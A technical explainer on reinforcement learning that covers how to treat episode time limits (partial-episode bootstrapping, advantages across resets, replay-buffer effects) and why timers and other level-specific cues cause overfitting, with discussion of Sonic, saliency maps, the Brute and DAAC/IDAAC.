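The algorithm needs the value of the state in which the episode stopped, but the software may not provide that state. A simulator that runs thousands of robots in parallel usually resets each robot as soon as its episode ends, so the next observation the learning code receives is the first one of the new episode. If the code bootstraps from that observation, it credits the robot's last step with the value of the new episode's starting state. The environment therefore also has to pass on the observation from just before the reset.

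How the code handles this observation depends on how the algorithm uses its data. PPO trains on each batch of experience soon after collecting it and then discards it, so the code can immediately compute the value of the last state, discount it and add it to the last reward. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) did this for a four-legged robot in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

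Soft actor-critic (SAC) stores past steps in a large replay buffer and repeatedly trains on random samples from it. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sabatini, Li and Hutter (2026) explain why a value computed when a step is collected goes out of date in the buffer. The value network keeps changing, so the stored value no longer matches the current estimate. The policy changes too, and SAC's target should use the action the current policy would take in the last state, not the one the policy would have taken when the step was collected.

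Their solution is to store the pre-reset observation itself and recompute its value each time the step is used in training. They also store two flags with each step: *d*, which is 1 if the episode stopped for any reason, and *b*, which is 1 if it stopped because of the time limit. The code multiplies the next state's value by *b* + 1 − *d*, which is 1 on an ordinary step or at a time limit, and 0 after a fall.

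Sabatini and colleagues also use targets that add up five real rewards before they bootstrap. If the time limit comes after the third of those steps, the target stops there:

$$y = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3\,\hat v(\text{last state before the reset})$$

With these changes and better-calibrated exploration, SAC matched PPO's rewards on simulated four-legged robots and exceeded them on humanoids. The comparison tests all the changes together, so it doesn't show how much the time-limit correction contributed. The correction is no longer controversial for algorithms with a replay buffer. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies it as standard practice.

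### Advantage estimates across a reset

PPO needs more than a one-step target. Its measure of whether an action turned out better or worse than expected is the advantage. The usual method, generalized advantage estimation, starts with the surprise at each step:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma\,\hat v(s_{t+1}) - \hat v(s_t)$$

Here *r<sub>t</sub>* is the reward for the action taken in state *s<sub>t</sub>*. The method then works backward through the batch and adds a share of each later advantage to the one before it:

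$$A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,A_{t+1}$$

The number λ, often 0.95, sets how quickly this share fades.

At every boundary, the code must set the value that follows the last step and determine whether later advantages carry back across the boundary. Zehnder (2026) gives the rules in *rl-triton*, a library of fast code for these calculations. After a termination, the next value is zero and nothing carries back. After a truncation, the next value is that of the saved last state, and nothing carries back because the next row of data belongs to a different episode. If a batch ends mid-episode because the code has collected enough data for an update, the next value is that of the agent's current state, and there is no later advantage to carry back yet.

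An example is the last three steps in a batch from the pole task, with a reward of 1 per step, γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95. The value network is still learning and gives an upright pole a value of 50, so an ordinary step has a surprise of 1 + 0.99 × 50 − 50 = 0.5.

| | Pole falls (termination) | Time limit (truncation) | Batch runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value after step 3 | 0 | 50, saved last state | 50, current state |
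| Surprise at step 3 | −49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of step 3 | −49 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Advantage of step 2 | −45.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Advantage of step 1 | −42.4 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

If the code treats the time limit as a termination, the numbers in the first column apply even though the pole never fell. PPO would then make all three actions less likely, but there was nothing wrong with them.

The last two columns contain the same numbers, but the cases differ once more data follows. Suppose the time limit comes in the middle of a batch, and the first step of the next episode has an advantage of 10. If the code correctly uses 50 as the next value but doesn't stop the carry, step 3 gets an advantage of 0.5 + 0.9405 × 10, or 9.9. The agent would get credit for something that happened after the reset, which its action did not cause.

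Rudin and colleagues ran episodes of up to 20 seconds, or 1,000 steps, but trained on 24 steps at a time from each of 4,096 robots, so time limits could fall anywhere in a batch. They note that many implementations assume that time limits never occur or occur only on a batch's last step. A value network can learn to predict a fall from the robot's posture, but theirs had no information about the episode time and could not predict a time-out. When they bootstrapped at the time limit, the network's prediction error dropped sharply and total reward rose by about 10% to 20%, on both flat and rough terrain. The robots could also learn without this correction.

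### Training on short episodes for long tasks

On this view, an agent can also learn from short episodes how to act for much longer ones. Pardo and colleagues used partial-episode bootstrapping to train the one-legged hopper in episodes of only 200 steps. It then hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time. Giving the agent a clock would not have helped, since the time-aware hopper learned to dive at the deadline.

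"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" also compares PPO with and without partial-episode bootstrapping on Hopper and on Walker, a two-legged robot. Both versions trained in episodes of 300 steps, and standard PPO also trained with the default limit of 1,000. Test episodes could last up to a million steps. The agent with bootstrapping did significantly better than standard PPO, even though its training episodes were short.

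That comparison is weaker evidence of endurance than the length of the test suggests. The score was the discounted sum of rewards, and with a discount factor of 0.99, the first 300 steps carry about 95% of the weight. An agent that fell at step 400 would lose very little of its score. The better scores mostly reflect better movement early in the test, and the million-step run is stronger evidence that the behavior lasts.

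*Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) found significant improvements with a different algorithm, TD3, and a different physics simulator. The gains were largest for Ant, a four-legged robot, and HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, which both reach the 1,000-step limit more readily than the other robots. This is expected if the gain comes from correcting the targets at the limit, because an agent that usually falls before the limit has few such targets to correct.

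Pardo and colleagues built a harder test, the Infinite Cube Pusher. The agent controls a ball that pushes a cube across a walled floor to a target. When the cube touches the target, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the target jumps to a new random place. There is no reward for getting closer, and the task never ends. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. In a 1,000-step evaluation, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than standard PPO did.

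As a rough calculation, suppose a competent agent needs 40 steps per target. At a discount factor of 0.99, the first target is worth 0.68 at the start, and the endless series of targets is worth 2.04. A 50-step episode contains only the first target, so the standard agent misses the value of the rest. An episode may also stop when the cube is a few steps short of its target. The standard agent then learns from data in which a well-aimed push led to nothing, while bootstrapping passes on the high value of a cube that is nearly there.

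### Why replay buffers made the problem worse

Zhang and Sutton reported that a large replay buffer could ruin learning even in a very simple task. One of their tasks, the Difficult Gridworld, is a 20-by-20 grid with walls, a fixed start and a fixed goal. Each step costs 1 and there is no discounting. In the original version of their paper, from December 2017, the main test had a time limit of 200 steps. (The long limits and the bootstrapping described earlier come from a later version.)

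A run counted as successful if the agent's average return over 50 episodes rose above −70. Ordinary Q-learning, which trains on each step once as it happens, succeeded in all 30 runs. An agent that trained only on samples from a buffer of the last 40 steps also succeeded in all 30, and needed fewer steps of experience. It succeeded in only 2 runs with a buffer of 100 steps, and in none with a buffer of a million.

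Zhang and Sutton thought that the few important steps, such as the one into the goal, got lost among the many trivial ones. Pardo and colleagues suspected that the time limit was the cause. They reproduced the result, then changed the code to bootstrap at the cut-off. With that change, learning was much faster and the size of the buffer made almost no difference.

The reason is that a mislabelled time limit is a record of how the agent was behaving, and the behavior changes. Here is an invented example. Early in training the agent wanders about, takes 170 steps to reach a far corner of the grid, and spends its last 30 steps there. One in 30 of its stored steps from that corner therefore has a false ending attached to it. If the agent stays in the corner, the estimate settles at

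$$v = -1 + \tfrac{29}{30}\,v = -30$$

Suppose the goal is 40 steps from the corner. Walking to the goal has a value of −40, so staying in the corner looks better, even though an agent that stays there never reaches it.

An agent that acts on this mistake goes straight to the corner and spends perhaps 180 steps of each episode there, so only 1 in 180 of its new steps there has a false ending. If it learned from recent steps alone, its estimate would fall toward −180 and it would leave. A buffer of 40 steps holds only a fifth of an episode, so old records disappear quickly, but a buffer of a million holds 5,000 full episodes, and the agent keeps training on false endings from a time when it behaved differently.

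With bootstrapping, the agent stores the last step of an episode as an ordinary step, recording the cell it was in, its move, the reward of −1 and the cell it reached. This record stays accurate even if the agent's behavior later changes.

False endings may only partly explain the effect of buffer size. Zhang and Sutton repeated the test with a limit of 5,000 steps, which agents should hit much less often. The differences between buffer sizes shrank, as they should if time limits cause the harm, but didn't disappear. A very large buffer also slowed learning when the agent used a simple approximation instead of a table. Some early episodes may still have hit the limit, or large buffers may themselves slow learning. Pardo and colleagues tested their correction only on the version with a table and a 200-step limit.

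### Changing the discount at the reset

*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2016) proposes another way to handle the ends of episodes. It treats the agent's experience as one continuous stream, in which a reset is an ordinary step from the last state of one episode to the first state of the next. The discount factor can differ from step to step, and a discount of 0 on the reset step removes all later rewards from the return.

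White's example is a chain of three states in which every step gives a reward of −1. Moving right from the third state finishes the task and takes the agent back to the first state, with a discount of 0. Every other move has a discount of 1. Always moving right therefore has a value of −3 from the first state, −2 from the second and −1 from the third, as in an ordinary episodic task.

The discount has to depend on the whole step, not only on the state where the agent arrives. If every arrival in the first state had a discount of 0, moving *left* from the second state would also seem to finish the task, with a total penalty of 1. Finishing properly from there carries a total penalty of 2, so the agent would go back and forth between the first two states forever.

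White's scheme represents genuine endings well, but no discount on the reset step suits a training time limit. A discount of 0 treats the time limit as a termination, which is the original mistake. With the usual 0.99, the agent bootstraps from the starting state, as if the reset were part of the task. Partial-episode bootstrapping leaves the reset out of the data and uses the value of the state the robot was in when time ran out, without changing the discount factor. Pardo and colleagues therefore consider their method better suited to tasks like Hopper, which have no natural episodes.

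Sometimes the designer wants to bootstrap across a reset. Wan and colleagues trained robots on tasks where a fall led to a reset and a penalty of 10, but the rewards after the reset still counted. The robots took more risks. Over 10,000 test steps, a humanoid trained this way with SAC needed about 164 resets, compared with 1.4 for one trained to maximize only the rewards before the next reset. It also earned more reward per step, 8.0 compared with 6.2. Such a target makes sense if somebody will pick the robot up after each fall, but not if the robot has to stay on its feet.

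White also allows a boundary to end an episode only partly, by giving it a small discount instead of 0. In one experiment, a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, and turning carries an extra penalty, especially with the passenger on board. When the pickup had a discount of 0, the taxi took the route to the passenger with the lowest penalty and then had to make heavily penalized turns. With a discount of 0.1, the taxi took some account of what came after the pickup, so it arrived facing a better direction, and its total penalty fell from 8 to 7.7.

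### When the value at the cut-off is wrong

Bootstrapping replaces rewards that the agent never saw with an estimate, so the result depends on how accurate that estimate is. If an agent earns a steady reward, with discount factor γ and a limit of *T* steps, rewards from beyond the limit make up γ<sup>*T*</sup> of the starting state's value. At a discount factor of 0.99, this is 0.004% for a limit of 1,000 steps, 5% for 300 and 61% for 50. Much of what the agent learns in the Cube Pusher therefore comes from its own estimates.

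The method fails completely if the agent never acts from the states where its episodes stop. For example, an agent might always start at the same place in a corridor, with the goal 60 cells from the start, a limit of 50 steps, a reward of −1 per step and a table of values that begins at zero. It can reach cell 50 only as time runs out, so it never takes a step from there, and the estimate for that cell remains zero. Even with correct learning code, the target for the move into cell 50 is therefore −1 + 0, the same as if the time limit were treated as a true termination.

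Varying the starting position fixes this. If some episodes begin in cell 30, the agent can reach the goal from there and learn that cell 50 has a value of −10. It can then use that value when an episode that began at the start of the corridor stops. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs reliable predictions, and recommend starting states that are random enough for the agent to explore adequately. They also suggest taking advantage of this chaining by starting training near the goal, gradually moving the start farther away, and stopping each episode as soon as the agent enters a state it already knows well.

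Standard benchmarks often provide little variety in starting states. Reda and colleagues trained simulated robots from a nearly fixed pose and tested them from more varied ones. When they drew each joint's starting angle from half its full range, the two-legged walker scored 199, compared with 1,792 for one that had trained on the same varied poses. HalfCheetah's score didn't drop. These scores measure policies, not value estimates, but a value network trained only on the same narrow range of states has no better basis for its predictions. More variety also lowered the walker's score when it trained and was tested on the same range of poses, from 2,459 with the nearly fixed pose to 585 with the full range of joint angles.

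The hopper could learn from 200-step episodes because hopping is repetitive. The states it passes through at step 5,000 look much like those at step 150, so a value learned early remains accurate later. This is no longer true when part of the state drifts slowly over time. In the swimming task that Wan and colleagues ran without resets, the angle of the robot's front segment drifted far outside its usual range. When they converted the angles in the observation to the equivalent values within a single turn, three of the four algorithms improved by between 347% and 1,608%. The conversion kept the observations familiar to the agent without changing the physics. Drift can't always be removed so easily. For example, a policy trained on 200-step episodes has no experience of a nearly empty battery.

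Overestimating the value of a state at a cut-off is especially harmful because the agent learns to seek out that state. The Farama Foundation treats an episode as truncated when a robot leaves its permitted area, so the learning code should bootstrap from a state outside the area. If the estimate there is too high, the robot learns to head for the edge, but the episode stops whenever it gets there, so it never observes that the expected reward doesn't come. Time limits carry less of this risk because a robot can't choose to reach step 1,000 early and usually passes through similar states in the middle of other episodes.

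Partial-episode bootstrapping also limits how far ahead the agent can look. An agent with a clock can use a discount factor of 1, but with partial-episode bootstrapping and no discounting, every target for the balanced pole is 1 + *v*, one more than the current estimate, so the estimate grows forever. A discount factor just below 1 avoids this in theory but is hard to use in practice. When Wan and colleagues raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 on a continuing humanoid task, the robot's advantage over random actions shrank by 42% to 75%, depending on the algorithm.

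High discount factors cause trouble partly because they make value estimates so large. With a discount factor of 0.999, a steady reward of 1 adds 1,000 to the value of every good state, and estimation error obscures the small differences that should guide the agent's choices. Wan and colleagues subtracted a running estimate of the average reward from each reward. This generally helped, but performance on their larger tasks still declined as the discount factor approached 1.

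## The view that time should be kept out of the policy

An agent often has to act in places where it never trained. A game has many levels and a delivery robot visits many buildings, but the agent trains on only some of them. Its generalization gap is the difference between its average return on the training levels and its average return on unseen ones:

$$\text{gap} = J_{\text{train}} - J_{\text{unseen}}$$

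Suppose a game character runs to the right at a steady speed, and in one training level it comes to a pit at step 40. The rules "jump when there is a pit ahead" and "jump at step 40" earn the same reward on that level. The second rule can also cover several levels if something on the screen tells them apart, for example "jump at step 40 if the sky is blue and at step 55 if it is black". But only the first rule works on a new level, because the pit there can come at a different step.

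On this view, a policy for a family of levels should not depend on time. Removing the clock from the observation may not be enough, because other things on the screen can reveal the time, such as a steadily climbing score or a scrolling background. The argument doesn't apply when a real deadline changes the best action, since the time left is then part of the state.

### The timer in Sonic the Hedgehog

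The standard example comes from Sonic the Hedgehog, a video game in which the player mostly runs and jumps to the right. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues rewarded agents for moving right and trained them on 47 levels until they earned about 5,000 per episode. They then tested the agents on 11 unseen levels.

To find out what the agents responded to, Song and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the top left corner, along with clouds and background textures. The background moves left as Sonic runs right, so it also indicates progress.

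They then ran two experiments. In one, the agent saw only the scoreboard, and it still reached a reward of 5,000 on the training levels. In the other, a black rectangle covered the scoreboard throughout training. The average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with a small image network called NatureCNN, and from 1,130 to 1,250 with a deeper one called IMPALA. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the gains were about two and three standard deviations.

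The improvement is probably real but small compared with the overfitting. Even the better agent earned only a quarter as much on unseen levels as in training, and hiding the scoreboard closed about 3% of that gap. The figure is rough because the test used several starting positions in each level. Most of the overfitting must have had other causes, possibly including the clouds and textures that were still visible.

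The scoreboard-only experiment shows that the scoreboard was enough to earn a reward of 5,000, but not that an agent with the full screen relied on it as much, or that the clock was the important part. The same corner also shows the score and the number of rings Sonic has collected, and the rectangle hid all three.

The other counters may well have been more useful than the clock. The clock starts at zero in every level and always runs at the same speed, so the agent can't use it alone to identify which of the 47 levels it is in. An agent with only a clock would have to follow the same schedule of actions in every level. The score and the ring count depend on what Sonic has picked up so far, which differs between levels, so they could help the agent recognize a level and recall what worked there.

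An agent can also make progress in Sonic without using the screen. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), the report that introduced the Sonic benchmark, describes a simple script that does this by trying sequences of button presses and increasingly repeating the ones that earned the most. With a million steps of practice on each test level, the script averaged 1,904, while a PPO agent that could see the screen averaged 1,489 with the same amount of practice. Some of the scoreboard-only agent's 5,000 may therefore have come from running and jumping blindly. A run with a completely black screen would separate that part from the counters' contribution.

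### Whether Sonic has a real deadline

The clock is not a purely spurious cue in Sonic, because the benchmark's rules give each episode a deadline. An episode ends when Sonic finishes the level, loses a life, or has played for 4,500 steps, about five minutes. Covering the full distance earns a reward of 9,000. Finishing also earns a bonus that starts at 1,000 and falls steadily to zero at the time limit, so each step of delay reduces the bonus by about 0.22.

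The time therefore does affect how much reward is still available, but in practice the effect is slight for most of the episode. Nichol and colleagues note that discounting may prevent agents from using the bonus at all. With their discount factor of 0.99 and 15 steps per second, a reward 20 seconds away counts for only 5% of its full size. The time limit noticeably affects the discounted return only in roughly the last 15 seconds. The bonus also favors the same behavior, going faster, at every moment.

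Near the time limit, the clock could in principle improve the agent's decisions, because losing a life matters little when the episode is about to end. But an agent that reads the clock throughout a five-minute episode has many more opportunities to misuse it. The higher test scores with the scoreboard hidden suggest that the counters hurt performance more than they helped.

### Invariant and level-specific information

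Song and colleagues call this kind of failure observational overfitting. They describe what the agent sees with a simple formula:

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

Here *s* is the underlying state of the game, such as the positions of all the objects, and θ identifies the level. The function *f* produces information that means the same in every level, such as the pictures of the character, monsters and items. The function *g* produces information whose relation to the state differs between levels, such as the background, and *h* combines the two into one image. A policy that uses only the output of *f* earns the same reward whatever the background, so the background causes no generalization gap.

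A made-up example with single numbers shows why training doesn't favor *f*. Suppose the correct action is always equal to *s*. The agent receives two readings, *x* and *z*, and in the training level both are equal to *s*. Any policy of the form

$$a = \alpha x + (1-\alpha) z$$

is then correct, whatever the value of α. If both weights start at zero, training increases them equally, because the two readings are always identical, and it stops at α = 0.5. In a new level *x* is still *s* but *z* is −*s*, so the agent's action is 0.5*s* − 0.5*s*, or zero. If training had included a level of each kind, only α = 1 would have been correct in both.

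Song and colleagues proved a similar result for a one-step control problem with a linear policy. Gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that depends on *g*, so a generalization gap is unavoidable. In longer control problems, they found that the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of level-specific inputs.

They also tested how well different networks could memorize levels when shown only the output of *g*, as in the scoreboard-only Sonic experiment. In a linear control problem, NatureCNN could memorize 30 levels but not 50. IMPALA could memorize two but not five, and a larger version of IMPALA failed even with two. But the larger IMPALA generalized best and NatureCNN worst. A network's design can therefore discourage shortcuts even if nobody has identified them.

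The timer fits this formula less neatly than the clouds do. A clock reading of 40 seconds means the same thing in every level, so by the formula's definition it belongs to *f*. But the right action at 40 seconds differs between levels. Because a cue with a fixed meaning can still be a poor basis for choosing actions, it is hard to decide in advance which cues to hide.

Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, avoid that decision. They argue that all levels of a game are one problem with one set of rules, and that each level only takes the agent through a different part of it. On this view, relying on a timer or a cloud is ordinary overfitting to the situations the agent saw. Their method randomly swaps neighboring features inside the network during training, so that the policy can't depend on exact visual details. This improved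 generalization, but the method doesn't target time specifically.

### How much a saliency map can prove

The saliency maps in the Sonic study use a method from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. The method blurs a small patch of the image and measures how much the network's output changes. If **u** is the list of scores the policy network gives to the possible actions, and **u**′ is the list after blurring, the saliency of the patch is

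$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \mathbf{u} - \mathbf{u}' \rVert^2$$

Repeating this across the image produces the map.

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on agents that had a known shortcut. They added a few "hint pixels" to the top of each frame in three Atari games. The pixels encoded a strong player's most likely action for one group of agents and were random for a control group. All the agents learned to imitate the strong player and reached or exceeded human scores. The researchers couldn't tell the groups apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly because the first group focused on the hint pixels.

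The saliency maps also helped non-experts. Of 31 students who watched one agent from each group play Breakout, 35.5% at first picked the control agent as having the more robust strategy, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps.

This experiment shows that saliency maps can reveal a shortcut when there is one. It is riskier to infer from a bright region why an agent behaves as it does. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) collected 46 claims about agents that other researchers had based on saliency maps, and found that only three came with further experimental evidence.

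Atrey and colleagues then tested several such claims by changing the game itself. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall, agents are well known for digging a tunnel through the wall. One claim was that the agent aims at tunnels, because saliency maps highlight them. When the researchers moved the same tunnel to another part of the wall, the highlighting did not move with it as it should if the claim were true.

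Their test on Amidar, a maze game similar to Pac-Man, is the closest parallel to Sonic. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. One possible explanation was that the agent used the score to track its progress and had memorized which move to make at each score. Atrey and colleagues changed only the displayed score, either keeping it fixed, making it count down from 3,000, resetting it to zero every few steps, or replacing it with random numbers.

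The changes reduced the agent's reward to different degrees, usually because it died earlier, and the scores that jumped around were the most clearly harmful. So the agent depended on the displayed score, but the score's saliency hardly changed whether the agent was playing well or badly. The saliency map highlighted something the agent used, but didn't show how the agent used it or how much it mattered.

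Song and colleagues support their conclusion with a saliency map and with experiments in which hiding the scoreboard changed the test results. But they hid the scoreboard during training, so their experiments measure what agents can learn with and without it. The Amidar experiment instead changed what a trained agent saw, which measures what that agent relies on. The equivalent for Sonic would be to alter only the clock's digits while a trained agent plays. A drop in reward would show that the agent relied on the clock and not just on the counters next to it.

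### Memorized action sequences

In the extreme case, time is the only input a policy needs. If a game always starts in the same state and the same actions always have the same results, an agent can succeed without looking at the screen, by memorizing which action to take at each step.

The Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games that many researchers use for testing, originally worked this way. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm called the Brute that takes advantage of this. The Brute records every sequence of actions it has tried, repeats the best one so far, and occasionally makes a random change to look for a better one. In an earlier evaluation, it beat the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

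Machado and colleagues' remedy, called sticky actions, gives the game a 25% chance at each frame of repeating the previous action instead of performing the new one. Unlike an agent that watches the screen, an agent that follows a fixed list of actions can't correct for the delay. If the list contains ten changes of action that must each happen on an exact frame, the chance that all ten happen on time is 0.75<sup>10</sup>, or about 6%.

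The table compares the Brute's average game scores with those of DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network and takes the screen image as input.

| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
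| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute beats DQN at Asterix and Space Invaders when there are no sticky actions. Adding them makes the Brute do badly at every game, while DQN's scores barely change. Machado and colleagues say that starting each game from a randomly chosen state is less effective, because everything after the start is still predictable and methods like the Brute still do well.

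DQN's steady scores don't rule out subtler memorization, however. An agent can watch the screen closely enough to correct for small delays and still have learned only one level. Sticky actions make precise timing unreliable, but a rule such as "after about 20 seconds, start going left" still works after a delay of a few frames. The Sonic benchmark similarly delays some actions at random by a sixtieth of a second, yet the script that ignores the screen still scored better than PPO.

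Varying the levels is a stronger test. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates as many levels as needed. The games have no sticky actions, and the same actions in the same level always have the same result, but a list of actions that works in one level won't work in the next.

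To show how much this matters, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on levels that always came in the same order. An agent advanced when it completed a level and returned to the first when it failed. In most of the games, the agents became good at the first several levels and seemed to be making progress. Tests on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the games in general. In the normal version of Procgen, agents needed as many as 10,000 different training levels to close the generalization gap.

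### Why value depends on the length of a level

So far, the agent has used time because it helps to choose actions in the training levels. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) gives another reason, which applies even when time doesn't help the policy. The value function needs information about how long a level is, and in most agents that learn from images, it shares most of one network with the policy.

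Their example is Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a goal that is always somewhere to its right. It can see only part of the level at a time. Two levels begin with essentially the same scene, apart from a black background in one and a blue background in the other. The right action is the same in both. But a standard PPO agent finishes the black level in 24 steps and the blue one in 50, so the values differ. With the discount factor of 0.999 used in these experiments, they are

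$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51$$

If the network can't tell the levels apart, its best estimate for both is the average, 9.64. It can reduce the error only by recognizing the level, and the background color is an easy way to do so. The shared part of the network then carries information about the background, and the policy may depend on it too. In an unseen level, the background doesn't indicate the length, so a policy that depends on the background may fail.

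Garcin, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, express the same idea as a sum. The value in a particular level *i* is the average value over all levels in which the agent could have made the same observations, plus a correction for that level:

$$V_i = V_{\text{all levels}} + v_i$$

A network can learn the first term without identifying the level. To reduce its training error to zero, it also has to learn *v<sub>i</sub>*, which does require identifying the level. Across the Procgen games, Garcin and colleagues found that agents whose networks contained more information about which level they were in had smaller value errors and larger generalization gaps.

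Raileanu and Fergus report the same pattern. As they increased the number of training levels from 200 to 10,000, PPO's test scores improved while its value estimates became less accurate. They also tracked the estimates during a single Ninja level. The estimate from an agent trained on 200 levels rose in a nearly straight line as the goal came closer, as if it were based on the number of steps left, but the estimate from an agent trained on 10,000 levels didn't follow this pattern.

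Difficulty, though, probably affects a level's value more than length does. The PPO agent averaged 7.3 on Ninja's training levels, so it reached the goal in roughly 73% of episodes. A level that it always completes would be worth about 5 more than one it completes half the time, while the difference between 24 and 50 steps changes the value by only 0.25. Training therefore strongly favors a value function that recognizes hard levels as well as long ones. The argument for keeping information about length out of the policy applies equally to difficulty, so hiding only the time would leave much of the problem in place.

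### Separate networks and a loss that hides time

Raileanu and Fergus's first remedy is to use separate networks for the policy and the value function. The value network can then memorize the length of every training level without affecting the features the policy network learns.

They argue that separation alone isn't enough, because the training signal for a policy is weak and noisy. In a shared network, predicting values trains the early layers to recognize objects on the screen. They therefore also train the policy network to make predictions, but of each action's advantage instead of values.

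The advantage depends much less on the length of the level. In the short Ninja level, wasting one step lowers the return by 0.0098, and in the long one by 0.0095. The values of the two levels differ by 0.25, but the cost of the mistake is almost the same. Raileanu and Fergus call this method DAAC, for decoupled advantage actor-critic. ("Actor" is a common name for the policy and "critic" for the value function.)

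Their second method, IDAAC, also tries to remove information about time from the policy network. It adds a third, smaller network, the discriminator, which receives the policy network's internal features for two observations from the same episode and estimates the probability *D* that the first observation came earlier. The discriminator trains to get the order right. At the same time, the policy network trains to make this impossible by minimizing

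$$L = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log D - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-D)$$

This loss is smallest, at 0.69, when *D* is 0.5 and the discriminator favors neither order. It rises to 1.20 when *D* is 0.9 or 0.1, whether or not the favored order is correct. If the features don't reveal which observation came first, they can't reveal how many steps are left either.

Raileanu and Fergus trained each method on 200 levels of each Procgen game and tested it on the full range of levels. The scores below are averages over all 16 games, with standard PPO set to 100. PPG, an earlier method that also trains the policy and the value function separately, had the best test score of the methods they compared with their own.

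| Method | Training levels | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC (separate networks, advantage prediction) | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC (the same, plus the time-hiding loss) | 132.2 | 163.7 |

DAAC did worse than PPG on the training levels but better on the test levels, as expected if PPG relies more on memorization. Further experiments on four games indicate that both parts of DAAC contribute. Test scores were lower when the policy network predicted values instead of advantages, or when a single network did everything.

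The time-hiding loss added only 1.4 points. The standard deviation between runs was about 6, and there were ten runs of each method, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance. In Ninja, the game that motivated the method, the test score was 6.8 both with and without the loss. The largest improvement was in Plunder, from 20.7 to 23.3, where the results also varied a lot between runs. Of the six strengths that Raileanu and Fergus tried for the loss on Procgen, the weakest worked best. (On a set of control tasks with distracting videos in the background, a strength 100 times greater worked best.)

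There are two plausible reasons for the small effect. First, the loss trains the policy network to hide the order of observations within an episode. A background that stays black throughout doesn't help the discriminator infer that order, so the loss doesn't train the network to discard it, even though it identifies the level. Second, the loss can remove information that the policy needs. Carrying a key shows that an agent is further along than one still looking for it, but the agent also needs that information to choose its actions.

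Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge that hiding the remaining time won't help with every problem. They expect it to help most when the agent sees only part of its surroundings, has to reach a goal, and faces episodes of varying length, as when it navigates different buildings. They also say they have no firm theoretical explanation of why predicting the advantage improves generalization.

### What the policy and value networks learn when they are separate

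*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) examines what the actor and critic networks learn. The paper describes an agent that inspects parts on an assembly line. The agent only needs to know whether the current part is defective to decide whether to accept or reject it, but it needs to know how many parts are left to predict its future reward. In this example, the remaining time is relevant to the value function but not to the policy.

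For PPO agents on Procgen, the table shows how much the information in each network's internal features changed when the policy and value function had separate networks instead of a shared one.

| Information about | Policy network | Value network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the current state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
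| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The first row supports Raileanu and Fergus's main claim. With separate networks, the value network holds more information about the level and the policy network holds less. Garcin and colleagues also prove that this information limits the generalization gap:

$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{\frac{2D^2}{n}\, I}$$

Here *n* is the number of training levels, *I* is the information in the policy network's features about which level the agent is in, and *D* is a constant that depends on the range of possible returns. Reducing *I* by 20% lowers this upper limit by about 11%, as does training on 25% more levels. *I* can't always be reduced to zero, because the right actions may be more common in some levels than in others.

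The last row may help explain why the time-hiding loss added so little. A separate policy network already discards nearly all the information about whether two observations are consecutive. Whether they are consecutive is a different question from which came first, but the result suggests that the network retains little information about time when it doesn't also have to predict values.

The second row is harder to reconcile with the idea that information about value is bad for the policy. This information increased by 37% in the policy network, even though that network no longer predicted values. Garcin and colleagues attribute the increase to the data. The value network influences which actions the policy learns to prefer, and it leads the agent to situations whose value is easier to read from the screen. The policy network therefore had more of this information available, though it was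 no better at extracting it.

PPG also deliberately trains its policy network to predict values, and it generalizes much better than PPO. This training uses large batches of data from many episodes, which Garcin and colleagues think encourages the network to learn what makes a situation valuable in *any* level. On this account, only the level-specific part of the value harms the policy.

Their results also contradict two of Raileanu and Fergus's claims about how to separate the networks. Predicting the advantage had no noticeable effect on performance, and separating plain PPO's networks improved both training and test performance without any extra prediction task. The benefit of separation is therefore better established than the benefit of either addition.

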